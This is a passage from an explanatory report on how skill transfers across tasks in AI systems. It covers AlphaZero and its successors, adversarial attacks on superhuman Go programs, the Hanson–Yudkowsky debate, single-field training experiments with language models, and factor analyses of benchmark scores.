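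Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but simulations of that move keep leading to good positions, so the search ends up selecting it 60% of the time. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%, and the next search starts with that better guess. The network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a stronger player to learn from. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the final network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

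After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Human games were useful at first but then became a poor guide to the best moves. The self-taught program also learned in an unusual order, taking a long time to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early.

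### One method, separate players

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design, and almost all the same settings, for AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. But they trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights.

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Time to overtake an earlier champion program | Final 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
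| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Training took only hours because 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated games at once. One chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play all 44 million.

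AlphaZero's trained networks could not play one another's games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, notes that AlphaZero did not achieve strict transfer learning, since a trained shogi network plays Go badly. The networks do not fit the other games' boards, because the chess network chooses among 4,672 moves on an 8-by-8 board, while the Go network chooses among 362 on a 19-by-19 board.

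So only the method transferred between games. But because each copy of the network started from random values, the experiment did not test whether a network that already knew chess would learn shogi faster. Some weaker transfer of skill might have been possible, but DeepMind had little reason to look for it when a fresh run took half a day.

People still had to supply the rules of each game, a way to represent the board and the moves, and a limit on how long a game could last. AlphaZero used the rules during both training and play to work out the position each simulated move would lead to.

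*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero removed that last requirement. One part of its network turns the board or screen into an internal summary. Another predicts how the summary will change after a move and what reward will follow. A third suggests moves and estimates the final result. The program then searches through these predictions instead of positions computed from the rules.

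MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly better at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero was not designed to play. Its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, and it beat the previous best system on 42 of the games.

MuZero wasn't given the rules, but it still had to practise on a working copy of each game that applied them. It used 20 billion frames per Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. In Go, the program kept getting stronger when it searched for up to a hundred times as long as in training, but on Atari, longer searches stopped helping at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute this to less accurate predictions on Atari. That is a problem for anyone hoping to use the same approach in business or medicine, where accurate predictions are even harder to make.

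### From games to algorithms and proofs

Researchers have also used AlphaZero's method on other kinds of problems by turning them into games. One such system, AlphaTensor, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks do most of their arithmetic. The obvious way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying Strassen's method twice reduces the number of multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices from 64 to 49.

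*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which used a technique from board games to improve matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI. Its game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler block and loses one point, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a finished game gives a correct algorithm, and a shorter game gives a faster one. AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. It also found methods that ran faster than human designs on particular chips. AlphaEvolve later searched for algorithms with language models instead.

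The adaptation took a lot of work. A turn in AlphaTensor's game has over a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in Go. Fawzi and colleagues designed a new network and gave it practice problems made by combining random simple blocks, so that they already knew a solution to each. They also found that a single network could learn to handle many sizes of matrix, and that what it learned on one size helped it with others. But these problems are much more alike than chess and Go are.

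AlphaDev writes short sorting programs one processor instruction at a time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) scored these programs on whether they sorted test inputs correctly and how fast they ran. AlphaDev's program for sorting three items used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its program for five items used 42 instead of 46. For lists of up to five items, running time fell by about 6%. A standard C++ library with several million users now includes some of AlphaDev's routines. AlphaDev also needed a new network, trained from scratch.

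AlphaProof applied a similar approach to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal (Google DeepMind, *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*, 2024). Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of hard problems.

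In two-player games, a system can practise against an opponent that improves at the same rate it does, but mathematics provides no such opponent. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind used a system based on its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof. AlphaProof therefore depended on problems that people had written and on a language model that could translate them.

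The table sets out what each system took from the one before it. For the last three, that means AlphaZero.

| System | Algorithm | Network design | Trained weights reused | What people supplied afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play and tree search, simplified | New single network | None | A run of 3 to 40 days; the rules of Go and a win as the reward stayed the same |
| AlphaZero | Almost unchanged | Same, with different inputs and outputs | None | Rules and results of chess and shogi; a separate run for each game |
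| MuZero | Extended to learn its own predictions | Similar, with a new part for predicting what follows a move | None | Atari simulators and scores; billions of frames of play |
| AlphaTensor | Extended to handle far more moves | New | None | The matrix game; a penalty per move; artificial practice problems; a new run |
| AlphaDev | Extended | New | None | The instruction game; tests of correctness and speed; a new run |
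| AlphaProof | Based on AlphaZero's | New | None from the game programs | Lean as the checker; accepted proofs as the goal; 80 million statements; a new run |

All these tasks are well-specified, with exact scoring, and each attempt takes so little computation that a program can make millions. Much of AI research lacks at least one of these advantages. If each attempt were a small training run costing $1,000, making 44 million of them, as AlphaZero did in chess, would cost $44 billion. A method that learns from far fewer attempts could avoid this problem, but the research on game-playing systems did not produce one that needed few enough. Even a version of MuZero designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per Atari game, more than a month of continuous play.

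### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Skill can fail to carry over even within a single game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but human amateurs can beat the attacker.

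The attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other top programs that had never played the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned to use it and beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

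A person who understands why a surrounded group dies in Go can apply the idea to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo had apparently learned something that worked only on the shapes that came up often when it played itself, and rings were rare in those games. Its results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness, because those opponents did not build rings either.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this attack. They tested a version of KataGo that had trained on positions of this kind, ran repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replaced the usual network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

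KataGo is still a strong player. The attackers could play a fixed program as many times as they liked until they found a weakness, which no human champion has ever had to face. A champion who lost to the trick would also probably learn from a game or two. But the result is a reason not to infer from a very high average score that a system has grasped the general principle. A system that designs AI could have similar gaps, and they would matter most when it worked on problems unlike those it had practised on.

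### The 2017 exchange

AlphaGo Zero revived the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether AI ability comes from a few powerful insights or a large stock of knowledge. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for the insights. ("Foom" is the pair's word for a sudden leap in the abilities of one AI system.) AlphaGo Zero played better without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. Yudkowsky also pointed to how fast Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any person, without the kind of self-improvement he had emphasised in the original debate.

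The program's test results support his view that design is important. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same games and found that using a newer type, called a residual network, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about another 600. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. But residual networks came from image recognition research at another company. This is another example of transfer of method, and it fits Hanson's picture of many groups contributing parts better than the picture of one team working alone.

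Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple general tools. Computers have long sorted lists better than any person, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions on many scattered problems. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that the next one, or the one after it, would let a small team outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and Hanson thought the detail mattered more than the overall design. He thought the best evidence would come from seeing how complex systems with broad abilities were, once they existed.

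Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can produce all its own data. He expected that Hanson's side might point to the many facts about the world that humans have gathered over centuries. He argued that this would slow AI down only if AI were also unable to absorb those facts quickly, even though people learn them from one another. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

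Systems with broad abilities now exist. By Hanson's test, they support Yudkowsky's position, because language models use a fairly simple network design, repeated many times. Yudkowsky has since said that reality turned out more extreme than his position in the debate, because so little complexity was needed. He also concluded that scale alone might take AI to human level or beyond without self-improvement, so he came to think it more plausible that AI would spend some time at human level.

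But these models owe their breadth to human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Go's rules contain everything a player needs to know, so a program can rediscover what humans know about the game and surpass it, but it can't learn about kidneys or contract law that way. Hanson was closer to the truth about the value of accumulated content than the Go result suggested.

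The assumption Yudkowsky wanted to test has therefore only partly held up. AI absorbs what people have written down very quickly, since a training run takes months and covers more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But it still has to wait for the results of new experiments. A game in which the program generates its own data can't help measure how much that wait slows AI down.

The evidence so far gives neither side much support on the original question of whether one small team could overtake everyone else. Several companies have built models of broadly similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. But people were still doing most of the research, and the 2008 debate was about what happens after AI takes over that work.

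### General-purpose models and unfamiliar games

A language model can play many different games with one set of weights, which AlphaZero could not do. Well-known games are a poor test of how general this ability is, because the model's training data may include thousands of chess games and several walkthroughs of an old video game. Testing generality requires games that the training data cannot have covered.

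The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of this kind, in March 2026. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. People could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1% at the release.

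Those models were already good at programming and mathematics, so their low scores were evidence that being good at these subjects did not automatically make a model able to learn an unfamiliar game in a few minutes. The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because a model that finishes a game very inefficiently gets little credit. Companies have also released much stronger models since March, so the launch result is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

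A higher score would also need careful interpretation. Developers can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. If the model then does well on new games of the same style, it may have learned how to explore an unfamiliar situation, or it may have learned patterns specific to that style. Testing it on games built by different people on different principles would help show which it learned.

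## Experiments that train on one field and test on others

Researchers can isolate the effect of one field by taking a small open model, training it further on that field alone and measuring what happens in others. Testing finished models can't show where an ability came from, because companies train those models on many fields at once and keep the details secret. Most single-field experiments find some transfer of skill, but the gains come much more easily in mathematics and programming than elsewhere, and some only reflect a model learning to answer test questions in the expected form.

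### How the experiments work

Most experiments start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions. Researchers test it in several fields, train it on problems from one of them, and test it again to see whether it has improved in the others, called the held-out fields.

Researchers usually train the model by reinforcement learning or imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce worked answers that a stronger model wrote.

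An improvement in a held-out field is weak evidence of transfer by itself, because almost any further training can raise a base model's scores. For example, the model may produce the right answer but not put it where the grading program checks, and unrelated training may correct this. A good experiment therefore includes a control, a copy of the same model that gets an equal amount of training on something else.

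The test questions may also have been in the training data. Many collections of problems draw on the same competitions. Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2025) removed 27% of the problems as duplicates when they combined three mathematics collections for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Researchers can remove test questions from the data they add, but not from the text the base model was already trained on.

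Training on games avoids part of this problem, since a game of noughts and crosses can't contain the answer to an olympiad question. But measuring transfer still requires tests other than new rounds of the same games. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of training environments for language models, uses new rounds to measure learning within a game and separate reasoning tests to measure transfer.

### From games to mathematics

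In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 29 families of two-player games, most of them written by a language model. A second language model programmed each new game independently from the same rules, and the team rejected any game if the two versions disagreed. A model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable values) then played the games against itself, and a base model with 4 billion parameters learned to imitate it. The small model's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning rose from 45.5% to 62.5%. The small model then trained by playing against itself, which raised the average to 64.9%.

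In the control, the small model imitated the same teacher on an equal amount of reasoning material without games and reached 60.8%. This was a gain of 15.3 points, about nine-tenths of the 17.0 points it gained from imitation with games. The small model was mostly learning how a stronger model reasons, and the subject hardly mattered. Variety in the games helped a little, since training on only three games gave 60.6%.

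Those three games came from an earlier experiment, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They are noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and a negotiation game. The models learned by playing against themselves, as AlphaZero did, with no teacher to imitate. For comparison, other copies learned by imitating 25,000 games played by an expert model. The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

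| Starting model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Ordinary training might therefore have given the base models much of what they gained from the games.

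A model that played against random opponents did not improve on the reasoning tests, and one that played against a fixed opponent stopped improving once it had learned to exploit that opponent. Liu and colleagues also had a language model look for patterns in the reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. This is consistent with transfer, although a base model has surely seen plenty of case-by-case analysis in its training text. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that self-play can also teach rules that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen", and gives more weight to reasoning that could apply outside the game.

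*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used video games to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The model learned to play Snake and to judge how far a three-dimensional object had turned. Its score rose only from 47.7% to 50.6% on visual mathematics, but from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry and from 54.9% to 81.7% on questions about scenes of coloured blocks.

Correct feedback was essential. Training on Snake with random moves marked as correct barely changed the scores on visual mathematics and block scenes, and training by imitation lowered the visual mathematics score to 38.0%. The hints in the prompts also mattered. They included tips such as calculating distances on the grid, which is already a little mathematics. Training on Snake raised the visual mathematics score by 1.7 points with the hints and by 0.3 without them.

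Xie and colleagues report that their model beats one trained on mathematics by 28.7 points in geometry. That lead comes entirely from one of the two geometry tests, on which the mathematics model scored 3.8%, compared with 45.6% for the model it was built from. A drop that large looks more like a problem with how it formatted its answers than a loss of ability in geometry, and the mathematics model did better than Xie and colleagues' model on the other test.

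### Which fields gain from training elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues ran a broader comparison with a collection of problems called Guru. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science whichever field they trained on. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do only when they trained on that same kind of task.

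In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer 4-billion-parameter base model and 5,000 problems per field. The table shows scores at the start and end of training.

| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% → 66% | 11% → 20% | 21% → 30% | 2% → 6% |
| Science | 42% → 63% | 10% → 37% | 22% → 26% | 2% → 4% |
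| Logic | 36% → 61% | 8% → 22% | 21% → 98% | 3% → 6% |
| Puzzles | 40% → 58% | 11% → 29% | 20% → 33% | 2% → 29% |

The first two columns probably exaggerate transfer. The science test offers four answers per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10%. It must often have failed to give an answer the grading program could read. After training on mathematics or logic it was still below 25%, so those gains don't show that it learned any science. The starting score in mathematics also looks too low, because Liu and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 73.4% on the same test. The table's figures come from training logs, and a separate evaluation put the mathematics-trained model at 82.8%, so it did learn something. But most of the 18 to 26 points that every training field seems to add in mathematics could come from the model learning to present its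 answers.

Tidier answers explain the logic column less well. They should have helped all four models, but only the one trained on logic puzzles learned to solve them.

Training on one field can also lower performance in another. Cheng and colleagues found that training on only the harder mathematics problems, instead of a mixture, raised the score on a difficult competition from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on a basic programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%. The order of training also matters. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on mathematics after science cut the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, while training on mathematics first raised it to 40.8%.

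Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more negative conclusion. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems, and problems that overlapped with the tests were removed. Training on mathematics raised scores by 3.1 points in mathematics but lowered them by 1.8 elsewhere. It helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with the tests of law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge-based subjects did help with mathematics. None of the three models improved significantly overall in the fields it wasn't trained on.

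The choice of starting model probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that can already reason and present its answers has few easy gains left, which would also explain why the similar model in SPIRAL improved by only 1.4 points. The smaller figures are more relevant to AI companies, whose models have already been trained to do both.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the models they were built from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 in other fields. Answers in the wrong format can also distort these results. One of the starting models scored 3.3% on a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, which is far below what guessing would score. Such a low score is very weak evidence about medical reasoning, before or after training.

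### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The training method can matter as much as the field. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning for one and trained the other to imitate correct worked answers from a larger model.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
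|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |

The two copies became about equally good at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives sometimes, whereas imitation shifts its writing towards another model's style in every kind of text. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities and internal representations much less than imitation did.

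They also rated more than 20 published models with a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher, but a single test can distort the index. A third copy, which imitated short answers without long reasoning, scored 742 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 80 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. The third copy's score comes almost entirely from the planning test, where the base model did so badly that any sensible answer counts as a huge relative gain. Without that test, its index would be negative.

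Imitation doesn't always prevent transfer, since it produced most of the gain in GameSmith. This is compatible with Huan's result because GameSmith used reasoning tests, while the model trained by imitation in Huan's experiment did worst on everyday language tasks.

### New skills, old abilities or tidier answers

When training in one field raises scores in another, the model may have gained a new general skill, learned to use its existing abilities more reliably, or started writing longer or tidier answers. All three can happen at once.

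A model can score much higher once it learns to format its answers correctly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it didn't follow the answer template. Training it to imitate examples from a different task raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect directly by separating wrong reasoning from correct reasoning in the wrong form. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the base model's score on the same mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%. Of that 8.2-point gain, 1.2 points came from better form and the rest from fewer reasoning errors. A careful evaluation can therefore remove most of the problem, but many studies don't report this breakdown.

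Longer answers are harder to separate from better reasoning, since writing out more steps is one way to reason better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models on logic problems built from made-up words, so the problems carried no useful facts. Average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose by up to 10.7 points. The scores kept rising throughout training with the richest logic, which included rules such as "or" and "for all", but levelled off early with simpler logic. This is good evidence for a general skill, though the model may also have learned to write out more steps. Improvement doesn't always require longer answers, since in Guru, answers in programming, logic and tables became shorter as the models improved at them.

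To find out whether a model already had an ability, researchers let it try each problem many times. If it solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 80% makes it much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but only raises its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 from 96% to nearly 100%. If the success rate starts at zero and training raises it, the model has learned to do something it could not do before.

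By this measure, most gains in mathematics come from abilities the model had before training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model had solved only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the trained version. Two tokens can't contain a new skill, so the base model must already have had the ability.

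The measure is imperfect because a model can get some answers right by luck in 64 attempts, and the result depends on how randomly it writes. Results also vary by task and model size. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model lost its advantage over its base model at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one kept it. On zebra puzzles, in which a player works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, both Guru models solved problems that their base models did not. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that unfinished base models improved at both one attempt and 32 after training on mathematics.

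Controlling what the base model learns first is the best way to separate old abilities from new ones in an experiment. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) did this and found that reinforcement learning improved the best of 128 attempts only when pre-training had left the task largely uncovered and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This explains why studies of mathematics, which base models have read a great deal about, tend to find old abilities, while studies of unusual puzzles find new ones.

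The Guru results also weaken the case for broad transfer. The clearest new skills, such as solving zebra puzzles, appeared in tasks the models had practised. Transfer was clearest in mathematics and programming, where the base models already had some ability. The Guru models, which had practised zebra puzzles, scored 39% and 45% on them, while mathematics-focused models of the same size scored about 1%.

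Mastering a training task doesn't seem to improve transfer to other tasks. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), a very small model trained separately on each of 95 tasks. Training transferred best from tasks on which the model ended with middling scores, rather than from the ones it mastered. The mastered tasks may have had only a small range of possible answers to learn.

### Tasks without checkable answers

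Yin and colleagues also tested how much training on mathematics helps with open-ended conversation, where no program can check the answers. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 mathematics problems, using an answer checker, and another on 5,000 chat requests, using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like each reply. A language model then scored the replies on a standard conversation test.

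| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training helped with conversation, but chat training helped about twice as much and was nearly as good for mathematics. Using more checkable problems didn't close the gap in conversation. A published model trained on 46 times as many problems, from a wider range of subjects, reached only 30.3%. Chat training also did better on a second test that corrects for the length and style of replies.

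This makes it less likely that training on checkable problems alone would produce broad ability. But the results depend on which chat replies a language model rates highly, and that is very different from knowing whether a diagnosis or a research plan is sound. The law and medicine tests in *Breaking Barriers* cover more serious subjects, but their questions have set answers. None of these experiments measured performance on long, messy work.

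### Training on AI research itself

A few teams have used AI research as the training field. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained agents on automatically generated machine learning tasks, and the agents improved on two other sets of research tasks with different code, goals and scoring. Few of the training tasks resembled the test tasks, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement. In another test, the agents had to find better settings for training a small language model, and their first suggestions consistently beat the starting settings.

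*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested them on machine learning and data science tasks that they hadn't practised. It also used the same training recipe on a separate model for robot control. This is transfer of method, because the research agents did not learn to control a robot.

These tests all stay close to AI research. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on AI research tasks and then tested it in an unrelated field such as chemistry or law, although this would be the most direct test of whether skill at AI design improves other abilities. Such an experiment would need a control model given equal training in ordinary mathematics and programming, since AI research relies heavily on both. It should also start from a model that already answers questions well, so that tidier answers can't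 explain the gain.

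## Whether abilities rise together across fields

Outsiders can't run training experiments like these on the much larger models that might automate AI research, but they have those models' benchmark scores. Several teams have used the scores to test whether a model that is good in one field tends to be good in others.

### How one number can stand for many scores

An invented example shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. Eight models, four released last year and four this year, are tested on three benchmarks.

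| Model | Released | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Last year | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| B | Last year | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| C | Last year | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| D | Last year | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| E | This year | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| F | This year | 75 | 55 | 55 |
| G | This year | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| H | This year | 55 | 55 | 75 |

Any two of these benchmarks have a correlation of 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The best weights here are equal, so this sum, called the first component, is just a model's average score. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for

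share of variance = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

That share is 79% in the example, but would be 33% for three unrelated benchmarks. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation unique to each benchmark. Some studies therefore report a factor's share of only the variance that the benchmarks have in common.

The first component's 79% share does not prove that there is a single general ability, because the whole correlation comes from this year's models scoring 30 points higher than last year's in every subject. That would happen if developers had simply worked on all three subjects. Within either year, mathematics scores don't predict programming scores. Last year, for example, the two models that scored 45 in mathematics averaged 35 in programming, and so did the two that scored 25. Subtracting each year's average lowers the first component's share to 33%.

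### What the real scores show

Scores on real benchmarks also have a large first component. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between 77 base models, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people. They declined to call the common factor general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than human tests and included nothing spatial.

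Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed a more varied set of benchmarks, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. More recent estimates come from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
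|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The share is highest with the fewest benchmarks and lowest with the most varied set, as one would expect if the common factor partly reflects how similar the tests are. Krakauer also found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. Models may have begun to specialise, but the later figure is based on only four models.

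There is some evidence of a second dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance and that up to three components were larger than chance would produce. In Epoch AI's data, the second component was borderline. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and at many-step tasks but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

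### Why models can improve together without transfer

Bigger models tend to be better at everything. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built to the same recipe, the first component rises in line with the logarithm of training compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance across 19 reasoning tasks, and this factor looked like a stand-in for model size. After Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by the model's number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, that would lower the first component's share from about 66% to 51%, so size explains only part of the common factor.

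Kearns also built a statistical model that controls for size. It has two main factors instead of one dominant factor, and they account for 41% and 36% of the common variance. Controlling for size may explain little of this change, since a version that rescaled the scores in the same way but ignored size gave 41% and 37%.

Companies mostly keep the parameter counts of their newest models secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods.

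Even if a correlation remains after these adjustments, it may not come from transfer. Two models of the same size and date can differ in how much their developers spent on data and practice tasks, and a developer with more money will usually spend it on several fields. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, where every ability takes separate work and developers do all of it because customers want it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

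Epoch AI counts Claudiness, the tendency of some models to lead at computer use but trail at advanced mathematics, as a little evidence for the contingent world. Such models would be hard to build if a single ability governed everything. Companies' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries is further evidence, although they might buy these tasks even if the skills learned from them carry over widely.

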